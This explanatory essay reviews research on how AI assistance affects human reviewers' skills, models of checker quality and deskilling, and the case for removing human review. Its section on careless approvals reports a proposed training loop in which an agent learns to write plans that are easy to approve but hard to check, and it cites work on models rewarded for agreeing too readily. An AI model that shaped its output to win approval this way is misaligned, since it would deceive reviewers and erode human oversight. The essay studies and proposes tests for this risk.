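Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that even an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Immediately afterwards, the students took a test without AI, and those who had been allowed to use AI while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher. Some students broke the test's rules, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. On a test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group scored 3.9 points higher, though this difference could be due to chance.

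Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so harm is not the typical result. However, many of the AI tools in this literature were designed specifically for teaching, unlike workplace assistants, which are usually designed to get the work done.

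In the longest trial with working professionals, which lasted three months, the economist David Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of 133 American patent lawyers access to an AI tool. According to The Signal, an AI newsletter, lawyers who had used it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others on a later test without AI. The benefit was concentrated among senior lawyers, whose gain was 0.45 standard deviations. Among junior lawyers, both good and poor results became more common. Autor's team suggests that people may need basic expertise before they can turn help from AI into lasting skill. That would threaten the supply of reviewers, because juniors still have to acquire that expertise.

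The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, lists both writing new drafts and criticising existing ones among the tasks. Separate results for the criticism task would show whether junior lawyers became better or worse at finding faults, but the newsletter does not give them.

### Why the results differ

The timing of the test does not explain the pattern. Shen and Tamkin, Bastani's team and Liu's team all found harm when they tested people right after AI use, but He and colleagues also tested right away and found a benefit. Results from later tests also conflict. Contractor and Reyes found a probable gain after a week, while Fan cites a study of 120 people in which chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days. Timing does affect how to interpret a result, because a low score minutes after losing an assistant may partly reflect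 frustration.

The results better fit the explanation that people acquire the skill when they still have to make the judgement themselves. A programmer who asks for working code can finish the task without understanding it. He et al. argue that their students had to think about the AI's output to reach a diagnosis. The students could have avoided this by calling a nodule cancerous whenever the AI put the probability above 50%, but many evidently made up their own minds, since in the experiment with 336 students, those using AI departed from its correct predictions 16% to 23% of the time.

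Experiments that randomly steer people towards different ways of using the same AI provide stronger evidence, because participants don't choose for themselves. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, which show that making learners do the thinking usually helps but is not guaranteed to. In four of them, measures such as withholding answers or requiring notes raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, students using a tutor designed to guide them learned no more than those using ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice on using AI stopped some students from pasting in questions but did not improve their exam scores.

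Feedback may matter as much as practice. In Liu's experiments, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct one, with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin's programmers saw an error message when their code failed. In both studies, the AI therefore took away practice and added little feedback that people didn't already have. The study by He and colleagues mentions no feedback on the practice scans except the AI's output, so the AI gave students 15 mostly correct examples that the comparison group never had.

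This suggests that AI could help a trainee who would otherwise get little feedback and harm one who would otherwise learn from a good teacher. A radiology trainee whose senior colleague corrects every report already has a good teacher, so the gain He and colleagues found may not apply. None of these four experiments tested this by comparing AI with a senior colleague's corrections, and Shen and Tamkin list the lack of a comparison with human help among their trial's limitations.

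AI can also give feedback on the learner's own attempt. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

Outside the laboratory, people can also stop studying sooner. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, but they warn that students elsewhere may use AI to save time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined records from an online mathematics platform. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer after ChatGPT's release. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones. Other things changed over those years, but one would expect this contrast if students were handing their work to AI.

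### Is entry-level work shrinking?

People in many professions learn to spot mistakes by making them in junior jobs and having someone more experienced correct them. In law, for example, a junior lawyer drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up, and the junior revises it (Cline, 2026). This training could disappear if firms hire fewer juniors, or if the juniors they hire have AI write the drafts.

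Fan cites two studies, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), as early evidence that firms adopting AI have hired fewer junior staff. Such firms may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, and a fall in junior hiring does not show how many future reviewers a profession will lack. The Signal reports that only 1% of 379 job advertisements in corporate training were for junior posts, but without an earlier count, that figure cannot show a decline.

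The evidence that junior work itself is changing is more direct, but it is self-reported. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on interviews with junior software developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI answered such questions. They still asked about business rules and the overall design of the software. Most thought they learned less deeply with AI, and one expected never to be as good "as someone who grew up without artificial intelligence".

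In a November 2026 survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, developers said that when they programmed with AI they spent less time stepping through code to see how it ran, discussing problems with colleagues and reviewing other people's changes. They also said they received less feedback on their code, but found and fixed bugs about as often as before. Junior developers may therefore still get practice correcting faults, but with less help from people who could point out the ones they missed.

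## Why might better AI lead an organisation to keep weaker reviewers?

Gan and Gan, an economist and a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, built a mathematical model in which an organisation foresees its reviewers' loss of skill and accepts it, because good AI makes the skill less useful. Most accounts of skill loss instead treat it as a side effect that people fail to notice or prevent.

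In the model, people look for errors with help from an automated checker. At the imaginary hospital, this could be a second program that examines each drafted report before a radiologist signs it. The checker is sometimes unavailable, and everyone knows when it is. Radiologists lose part of their skill each period, and the hospital decides how much to spend on that skill, by having them do some routine work by hand or by training them. The hospital bears all the harm from missed errors and chooses the plan with the lowest expected total cost.

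### How skill and software add up

A fair measure of skill has to count false alarms as well as errors caught. Signal detection theory uses the sensitivity index:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of errors caught, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items wrongly rejected. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who rejects correct and wrong drafts at the same rate has a d' of zero. The programmers who caught 49% of wrong assertions and rejected 26% of correct ones had a d' of about 0.6.

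If the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions to the square of d' simply add up:

d'² = baseline evidence + human skill + checker.

The baseline is what people could detect without specialist training. The formula uses squares because the precision of independent pieces of evidence adds up, and d' grows with the square root of precision. Combining two equally good independent readings of a scan therefore doubles d'² but raises d' by only 41%.

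Suppose that radiologists wrongly reject 5% of correct drafts with or without the checker, and catch 50% of errors without it. Their d' without the checker is 1.645 and its square is 2.71, of which 0.25 comes from the baseline and 2.46 from skill. With the checker they catch 91.1% of errors and d'² rises to 8.96, so the checker contributes 6.25.

### Why extra skill loses value

The more evidence a hospital already has, the fewer extra errors it will catch by adding a little more. The table shows the modelled effect of raising the radiologists' skill from 2 to 3 on this scale, with false alarms held at 5%.

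| Checker | Errors caught with skill of 2 | Errors caught with skill of 3 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or out of service | 44% | 56% | 12 |
| Weakest in the model (adds 2.25) | 68% | 76% | 8 |
| Strongest in the model (adds 16) | 99.57% | 99.70% | 0.13 |

The extra skill catches about one more error in eight during an outage, but only about one more in 800 while the strongest checker is running. Maintaining the skill costs the same either way, so a hospital that buys a better checker gets less from that spending in ordinary times and stops investing in skill sooner. Gan and Gan prove this for a simplified two-period version of the decision and find the same pattern by computer in a version that runs indefinitely.

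### What happens when the checker goes down

The table compares three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker, to show how large the effect could be. The parameters are invented. Reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period, the checker is down 20% of the time, and an outage lasts about eight periods on average. The table starts after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time.

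| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors caught while it works | At the start of an outage | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker misses almost no errors while the checker is working. It has stopped all routine practice and kept only a little training, so when the checker goes down its people catch 21.5% of errors, compared with about 13% for people with no specialist training. The organisation starts to rebuild skill at once, but after ten periods it is 6 points behind the one with the weakest checker.

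These figures are not forecasts for a real hospital. The direction of the effect follows from the mathematics under certain conditions, but its size depends on the numbers Gan and Gan chose. The 21.5% is also a worst case, because it follows an unusually long run without outages. Averaged over many simulated outages, the same organisation catches about 28% of errors in the first period.

The recovery depends on somebody knowing that the checker has failed. If the hospital bought a new scanner whose images confused the checker, the checker might keep running and pass wrong reports, and nobody would know to start rebuilding. Gan and Gan recommend regularly scoring the checker alone on fresh cases to reveal such failures.

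An organisation can also respond to an outage by having its reviewers flag more cases. If the weakest reviewers in the table accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, they immediately catch 50.6% of errors without becoming more skilled. The hospital would then have to send many more scans for a second look, which is possible only if someone has time to look at them.

### The reserve needed while training takes effect

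A hospital might plan to retrain its radiologists when the checker fails, but that can't protect patients whose scans arrive before the training takes effect.

Gan and Gan illustrate this with separate, equally hypothetical numbers. Suppose that the hospital needs skill of 1 to meet its target, that 10% of skill disappears each period, and that new training first helps four periods after an outage begins. If the hospital starts with exactly 1, it has 0.9 in the next period, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have at least 1 throughout, it must start with

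1 / 0.9³ = 1.372,

or 37% more than the target seems to require. The power is three because skill fades three times between the first decision and the last one before help arrives.

Reviewers need far more skill to meet stricter targets. To catch 90% of errors without the checker at a 5% false-alarm rate, they need skill of 8.31, more than three times what the middle organisation keeps. The reserve for the wait raises this to 11.4. The organisation needs less if trainees will qualify during the outage or if reviewers will gain practice by working by hand.

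Planning this reserve requires knowing how long outages last, as well as the average share of time that the checker works. Many short outages and a few long ones can add up to the same 20%, but training that takes months is useless in a week-long outage. In the model, the organisation is also more willing to invest during an outage when outages tend to be long, because it expects the checker to stay down.

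### Could the weaker reserve be worth it?

The organisation in the model chooses correctly by its own standard. Over a long simulated history that includes outages, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During outages it misses more with the strongest checker (41.3%) than with the weakest (23.0%), but outages are rare enough that the gains at other times outweigh this. Starting from the same level of skill, its expected cost per period is 0.701 with the strongest checker and 1.835 with the weakest.

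If a rule required reviewers to always be able to catch at least half of errors without the checker, the cost with the strongest checker would rise by 0.106, or about 15%. In this example, the hospital could buy the best software, keep much better reviewers than it would otherwise choose to, and still have less than half the cost it would have with the weakest checker.

Whether an organisation should keep weaker reviewers depends partly on whether errors are more common during an outage. A faulty software update, for example, could both disable the checker and introduce errors, just when reviewers are least able to catch them. The calculation above assumes that errors are equally common at all times, so in such cases it would underestimate the reserve needed.

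Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about a worker's total output. In their model, a manager decides how much of the work to do with AI, knowing that AI use erodes the worker's skill. In one version, the worker's output is 1 without AI. With AI, it first jumps to about 1.11, then drops below 1 after about seven periods and settles at 0.98. These figures apply the rates from one of the paper's charts to an AI of middling usefulness. The manager still prefers to use AI this way because they value the near future more, so the early gains outweigh the small permanent loss. Caosun and Aral call the result a trap when the worker would have been better off without AI, for instance because the manager cares only about the next few quarters and the worker has a whole career ahead.

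An organisation has less incentive to maintain reviewers' skill when it doesn't bear all the harm from errors. If Gan and Gan's organisation with the middle checker bears only 30% of that harm, it keeps skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46 and catches 23% of errors at the start of an outage. Individual reviewers may not bear all the harm either. In Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a podcast about a working paper, the operations researcher Rob Shumsky explains that workers are most tempted to pass on unchecked output when AI is usually but not always right. In the paper's model, improving such an AI can reduce profits because the firm has to pay more to keep people checking. Making lost skills easier to relearn can also backfire, since people may then feel safe letting them decline.

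In the model of skill and effort in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), less skilled workers put in less effort as AI assistance increases, even if they care about their future. Those who care about their future still put in more effort than those who don't.

### Firms that keep people as a fallback

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, distinguish between AI becoming more capable, so that it does better work when it functions, and becoming more reliable, so that it functions more often. The firm they model decides how much work to route through a person who is worse at the task than the AI. Doing so lowers output today but helps keep the person able to take over.

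If there is only one firm and workers can't leave, the firm gives them less work as AI becomes more reliable, because it will need them less often. Making the AI more capable when it is running doesn't affect this decision, because the workers' skill matters only when the AI is down.

A more reliable AI also makes workers' skill harder to maintain. People learn partly by handling failures, so when the AI fails less often, they need to do more of the ordinary work to stay as skilled. With the learning and forgetting rates used in several of the paper's examples, keeping a worker's skill steady requires routing 57% of the work through them if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time.

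If a hospital's AI checker becomes more accurate but breaks down as often as before, in Gan and Gan's model the hospital invests less in its radiologists' skill, because the information they add while the checker works is now worth less. In the basic model of Singh and colleagues, the hospital's investment doesn't change. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether reviewers improve on the AI's work while it is functioning. If they make it worse, as Singh and colleagues assume, keeping them in routine review is justified only as practice.

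The result changes again when workers can move to another employer. Firms may then offer work that builds skill to attract people, and more capable AI can lead them to offer more of it. But a firm that trains people may lose them. In one numerical example with two identical firms, one trains its workers, while the other trains nobody, later hires some of the first firm's skilled workers and earns more (7.73 per worker compared with 7.47). A hospital that closed its training posts could gain in the same way, as long as others kept theirs open.

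### When better AI doesn't weaken reviewers

Gan and Gan's result depends on skill and software being substitutes, so that more of one makes the other less useful. Some tools, however, are more useful to skilled people. A program that shows a radiologist how a shadow has changed since last year may help an expert a great deal and a novice hardly at all. Improving it would give the hospital a reason to employ better radiologists. To identify such tools, Gan and Gan suggest measuring how much a tool adds to each person's d'² and checking whether it adds more for people who are better without it.

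Skill and software can also reinforce each other when an organisation limits false alarms to below about 2.3% and detects fewer than half of errors. Reviewers then need strong evidence to reject anything, and a little more evidence from any source brings more errors close to that threshold. This exception disappears once the checker and the baseline evidence alone catch at least half of errors.

Another condition is that the work itself stops maintaining skill. If people still exercise their judgement while using AI, or training cheaply replaces the lost practice, a better checker does not necessarily weaken them. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that when people retain enough practice, a population no longer risks getting stuck with heavy AI use and low skill.

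### Does weakness breed more weakness?

In Gan and Gan's main model, extra skill is worth most when reviewers have least of it. An organisation whose reviewers have become weak therefore gains more from training them, which is why it recovers. Better AI lowers the level at which reviewers' skill settles, but the decline stops there. For a ratchet, weak reviewers would instead have to give the organisation a reason to weaken them further.

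This could reverse in the exceptional case of very few false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and no checker, the first unit of skill raises detection by 8.0 percentage points and the second by 9.1. An organisation with poor reviewers would then gain slightly less from a small amount of training than one with better reviewers. The difference is too small to make a convincing ratchet by itself.

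The organisation can also recover because its managers can order training at any time. Nobody can do that in Lambiotte's model, where people mostly copy one another and occasionally choose at random, and a temporary advantage can have a lasting effect. In one simulation, few people used AI when AI-assisted work was worth 0.6, compared with 1 for an expert's unaided work. Raising the value of AI-assisted work to 1.2 for about 16 time units, then returning it to 0.6, left most people dependent on AI. If people reconsider their use of AI once a week, that is about four months of, for example, unusually low prices.

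A skilled person who still worked without AI also did about three times as much to help the population recover as an equally skilled AI user, whose ability was fading. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model a learner who relies on AI more whenever it seems to give better results. They find that more capable AI can widen the range of starting points from which the learner ends up with low skill. These models and Gan and Gan's differ mainly in whether somebody is responsible for the group's future skill and has the means to restore it, which is more plausible in a hospital than across a whole profession.

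### Careless approvals as training data

Weaker review could also change the AI. Mitchell and colleagues propose a training loop in which an agent learns from tired users' approvals to write plans that are easy to approve and hard to check.

Approval can become a weaker training signal when reviewers are tired. Suppose an alert reviewer approves 95% of an agent's sound plans and 20% of its flawed ones, while a tired reviewer approves 98% and 90%. The gap between the approval rates for sound and flawed plans is 75 percentage points for the alert reviewer but only 8 for the tired one. Anything else that wins approval, such as a confident summary, then has relatively more influence on what the agent learns. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they reward approval as a stand-in for correct work.

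The effect could also spread between organisations. A company that kept its own reviewers alert might still buy an agent trained on careless approvals from other organisations.

Some evidence supports the separate steps. Users of coding agents report approving requests with little attention. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on reward signals for coding agents, confirms that developers extract user feedback from past sessions and use it in later rounds of training. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that short-term preference signals will often reward AI for saving users effort but reveal little about whether it strengthens or weakens their abilities.

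Nobody has shown all the steps of this loop working together. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and report no experiment in which approvals from tired reviewers produced a model that was harder to oversee. They also note that developers increasingly use AI feedback in place of human feedback. They see this as a further loss of human correction, but it would also reduce the influence of careless approvals on training.

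One proposal is to track whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then give both models' work to fresh reviewers and compare how many errors the reviewers catch in each.

### A study that could test the model

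Existing evidence doesn't settle whether less practice makes reviewers worse at detecting errors. Gan and Gan propose testing this by studying teams that do a recurring task in which researchers can establish the right answers or plant errors.

The researchers would first measure everyone's skill. They would introduce a checking tool to the teams in random order, a method known as a stepped-wedge design. Every team would eventually get the tool, but the teams still waiting would provide the comparison group that the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. Throughout, the researchers would record how much people relied on the tool and how much practice and training they had. They would also repeatedly test people on new cases with the tool switched off.

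They would also assign extra training at random to some teams. If unaided detection fell among teams with the tool but not among those that also got the training, lost practice would be a likely cause.

Such a study would have to be large. In the invented example, a reviewer with the middle organisation's skill of 2.46 loses 0.37 in a period without practice or training. A test with 100 errors and 100 correct items measures d'² with a standard error of about 0.8, so it could easily miss that loss in one person. Testing 80 people twice this way would reduce the standard error of the average change to about 0.13, which is small enough to detect the loss if everyone lost skill at that rate. Researchers could also leave more time between tests, but the comparison group shrinks as more teams receive the tool, so a loss that takes many years would be harder to detect.

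It would count against the model if unaided detection stayed stable when people practised less, or if a small amount of training were enough to maintain it. Reviewers and the checker might also miss the same errors. Their contributions to d'² would then not simply add up, and the model would overstate how much they catch together.

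## Does poor human review justify removing the reviewer?

An organisation whose reviewers have become weak can train them, as the organisation in Gan and Gan's model does once its checker fails. It can also decide that review is no longer worth paying for. The argument for removal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewers rarely change what the AI produces.
2. Some of their changes make the result worse.
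3. Review costs time and money.
4. Therefore the organisation should remove the reviewers.

The earlier formula for the net value of review left out the harm described in premise 2. Let s be the share of correct drafts that reviewers spoil, and suppose that spoiling a draft does as much harm as missing an error. Then

V = N × h × [e × d − (1 − e) × s] − C.

The more accurate the AI is, the fewer correct drafts reviewers have to spoil to cancel the benefit of the errors they fix. If 2% of 10,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, they repair 100 drafts. Introducing errors into just over 1% of the 9,800 correct drafts would cancel that benefit. If only 0.2% of drafts are wrong and reviewers still catch half of the errors, spoiling about 0.1% of the correct drafts is enough.

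But premise 1 limits how much premise 2 can support removal, because reviewers who change 60 drafts in 10,000 can make at most 60 worse. Where reviewers hardly ever intervene, the case for removing them has to rest mainly on cost.

Review can take a lot of time. If each check takes three minutes, 10,000 checks take 500 hours, or more than eight hours for each of the 60 changes. That much time is worth spending to catch a tumour but not to correct a comma. Reviewing also wears people out. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue.

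### Do people improve on the AI's answers?

The broadest evidence for premise 2 comes from experiments that compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the results. Both analyses express differences in standard deviations.

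| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would on average have done better to use either the person or the AI alone.

How well the combination performed depended on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's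 own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI.

If they are right, the case for removing human reviewers gets stronger as AI improves, because the AI will outperform the human reviewer at more tasks.

However, the comparison is harsh, because the researchers could see whether the human or the AI had scored higher, whereas an organisation has to choose in advance. When the two are about equally good, chance will put one ahead and make the combination look worse than it is. The results also varied greatly between experiments. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the earlier experiments used simple classifiers, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current systems. The 2026 analysis partly answers this, since it found a similar pattern with generative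 AI, but only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Hardly any divided the work so that the person and the AI each did what they were best at. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, though the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that combining people and AI is a bad idea, and call for better ways of doing it.

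*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews real-world studies of American judges who receive a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Judges in several places often overruled recommendations to release people before trial, which raised detention rates. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. It is hard to establish whether the extra detentions were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The unequal treatment of defendants with the same score is stronger evidence that the overrides did harm.

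Green also cites a counterexample. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a program that scored families to help decide which to investigate, and they overrode many of its errors.

### Doctors working with AI, and AI working alone

Advocates of removing human reviewers now routinely cite a trial in which GPT-4 alone beat doctors who could use it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders gave marks for the final diagnosis, plausible alternatives, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

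The trial did not test the doctors as reviewers, though, because they never received the answers that scored 92%. They had to decide what to ask the chatbot, while the researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone. The doctors may have asked poor questions, stuck with their first idea or dismissed good suggestions.

A later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), used the same cases and scoring but changed how doctors and AI worked together. Seventy clinicians used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses.

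| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (mean) | 75% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the doctor did | 87% |

Everett and colleagues credit the redesign for the improvement. Participants' greater experience with generative AI may explain part of it, since 39% already used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that doctors cannot use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, another trial from the same period as Goh's, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in cases with no single right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without.

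The doctors in Everett's trial still did no better than the AI alone, so judging by these scores, the hospital could have saved their time by removing them. But other clinicians had already examined the patients, picked out what mattered and written it down. Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not support diagnosis by AI without a physician's oversight, partly because their study did not test how well an AI interviews a patient and collects that information.

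Microsoft's researchers have since addressed part of this objection. In October 2026 they published a study in *Science*, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), in which doctors and AI had to gather information for themselves. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, describes the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. The doctor or AI chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and a language model with access to the case file reveals only what they request. They can give a final diagnosis at any point.

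Microsoft's system, which coordinates a panel of AI "doctors" that propose and challenge diagnoses, was right on 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These gaps are large enough to make it implausible that a general physician should overrule such a system whenever the two disagree. If the doctors' successes on the hard cases were unrelated to the AI's, then in 100 cases the AI would be right and the doctor wrong about 53 times, while the doctor would be right and the AI wrong about six times. A doctor who always insisted on their own diagnosis would replace nearly nine correct answers with wrong ones for each AI error they corrected.

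However, a reviewer only has to judge whether a proposed diagnosis fits the patient, which is much easier than finding a rare disease in a list of thousands, and a doctor who doubts the diagnosis can order another test. The AI got 17% of the hard cases wrong, but the published scores compare doctors with AI, so they do not measure how many of those mistakes a doctor would catch when reviewing its work.

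The results also depend on which doctors the AI is compared with and what help they can use. Margondai and colleagues criticised the 2025 version because it used generalists and denied them search engines and colleagues' advice. The 2026 study let some doctors use references, which raised their score from 22% to 36%, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"; 박, 2026). In a real hospital, specialists or a team would usually take on such cases. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should better show whether the AI needs a reviewer there.

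### What a low override rate can mean

Managers who want to remove reviewers will probably start with the override rate, since they already have it. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 cases and override the AI in 60, correctly each time. The override rate is 0.6%.

| | AI errors | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, fairly good reviewers | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Worse AI, poor reviewers | 500 | 60 | 440 |

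In the first row, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and removing them would raise the number that get through from 40 to 100. In the second row, reviewers catch 12%, and removing them would raise the number from 440 to 500. Removal adds 60 errors in both cases, but the second organisation has a much more urgent problem because it already lets 440 errors through. It needs better reviewers, a better AI or no AI at all.

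The two organisations are easy to tell apart if somebody can recognise the errors. Each could take a random 500 of the 9,940 cases its reviewers approved and have experts work through them without seeing the AI's answers. On average, the experts would find about two errors in the first organisation's sample and 22 in the second's. This requires experts who can still do the work unaided, so an organisation should run the check before it lets them go.

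Some regulators have made the opposite mistake of treating a low override rate as a fault in itself. Green describes European and British data-protection guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a reviewer of an excellent AI ought to agree with it nearly all the time, and pressing that reviewer to disagree more would produce the harmful overrides described in premise 2.

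### Poor review may be the employer's own doing

Even solid evidence of poor review does not show that reviewers cannot do better. If the hospital gave its radiologists 30 seconds per draft, withheld the patient's earlier scans and paid them by the number of reports they signed, an audit might find that they missed most of the errors. That finding would reflect conditions the hospital chose, so it would not prove that people cannot review AI.

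If years of working with the AI weakened the skills of the radiologists who review its work, part of its advantage over them comes from that loss. A fair estimate of what the hospital has gained from the AI would compare it with radiologists who had kept up their practice.

Although the hospital caused the poor review, it can choose only between arrangements it can actually provide, and fixing the problem may be expensive. If good review takes ten minutes per draft and the errors are trivial, removing the reviewer may still be right. Some repairs also don't work. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice more, although the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations. The Everett trial shows only that one redesign helped with one kind of task. That is enough to refute the claim that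 poor review can't be improved, but the employer still has to find out what better review would cost.

### Rare errors that averages hide

Comparisons of accuracy usually count every mistake as equal, but a hospital cares how much harm each one does. Suppose that an ordinary error does one unit of harm and a grave one does 100:

| In 10,000 cases | Ordinary errors | Grave errors | Total errors | Total harm |
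|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 195 | 5 | 200 | 695 |
| AI with reviewers | 399 | 1 | 400 | 499 |

The reviewers in this invented example double the number of errors because they introduce minor errors into many correct drafts, but they reduce the total harm by more than a quarter. A study that reported only accuracy would support removing them.

In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue that this matters most for rare and unusual patients, since an AI has seen few of them in training. They cite a test in which five leading models interpreted a brain scan. One mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed, which needs fundamentally different treatment, and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. A single scan cannot show how often such errors happen, and a hospital would not normally choose general-purpose chatbots to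 read scans. Still, no one could have foreseen this error from the model's average score.

Scores on the final answer can also hide weakness in earlier steps. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a 2026 study of 21 models on 29 standard cases. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses earlier on, when a doctor has to decide what to rule out first.

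Testing more cases rules out rare errors only slowly. If an error has probability p in each case, the chance of never seeing it in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So a kind of error that never appeared in 304 cases could still affect almost 1% of similar cases, or nearly 100 in 10,000. To be reasonably sure that it affects fewer than one in 10,000, a hospital would need to test about 30,000 cases without seeing it.

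However, rare errors are not automatically a reason to keep human reviewers, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare and make grave mistakes of their own. The hospital would need evidence that its reviewers catch grave errors in particular. It could test them by planting such errors, since waiting for them to occur naturally would take years.

### Accountability and the power to refuse

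Some reasons for keeping a reviewer have little to do with average results. A patient or defendant may want somebody who can explain the decision, listen to an objection and answer for a mistake. Laws and professional rules often assume such a person exists. A reviewer can also refuse to carry out a decision the system was never meant to make.

Hallsworth recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. He judged correctly that the alarm was false. We can't infer from one success how often people overrule machines wisely, and the crew of the USS Vincennes overruled theirs with terrible results. But Petrov's case does show why an organisation might pay for thousands of uneventful shifts to keep someone who can overrule the machine.

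Green doubts that reviewers provide much accountability in practice. Frontline staff did not choose the algorithm, cannot change it and often have little time to question it, yet they take the blame when it fails. The officials and companies responsible can promote the algorithm to justify its use, then play down its role when it is criticized. Austria's public employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected.

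If a reviewer can only approve, removing them might make responsibility clearer, because senior officials could no longer blame the person who signed. This would work only if those officials accepted responsibility and people affected by the decision could take complaints elsewhere. Accountability is therefore a good reason to keep a reviewer only if that reviewer has real authority.

### The opposite conclusion from the same evidence

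Green accepts most of the claims about reviewers in the argument for removal but draws a different conclusion from them. He surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require. He argues that because oversight does not work, it cannot make a flawed algorithm safe to use.

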